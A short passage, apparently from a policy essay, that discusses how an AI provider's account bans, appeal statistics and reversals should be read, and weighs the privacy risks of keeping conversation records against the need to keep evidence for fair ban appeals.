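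Suspensions need stronger evidence because mistakes do more harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026. About 11 percent of appeals succeeded, and reversals amounted to 0.4 percent of bans. Neither figure is the error rate, because many wrongly banned users may never appeal, and those who do appeal are probably more likely than others to be innocent. The bans also cover many kinds of violation, including using Claude from unsupported regions.

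Long records create risks even if the provider takes no action. A thief could steal them, and Anthropic says government requests for data may include the content of conversations. Old records can also keep an honest person under suspicion after their work has changed. Keeping only stage probabilities and coded fingerprints, as in the cross-session design described earlier, would reduce these risks.

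But a fair review of a ban requires more than a few numbers. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes how banned users can request an investigation, and the reviewer may need to read the messages that led to the ban. The provider could keep those messages until the appeal is over and delete the rest of the history sooner.
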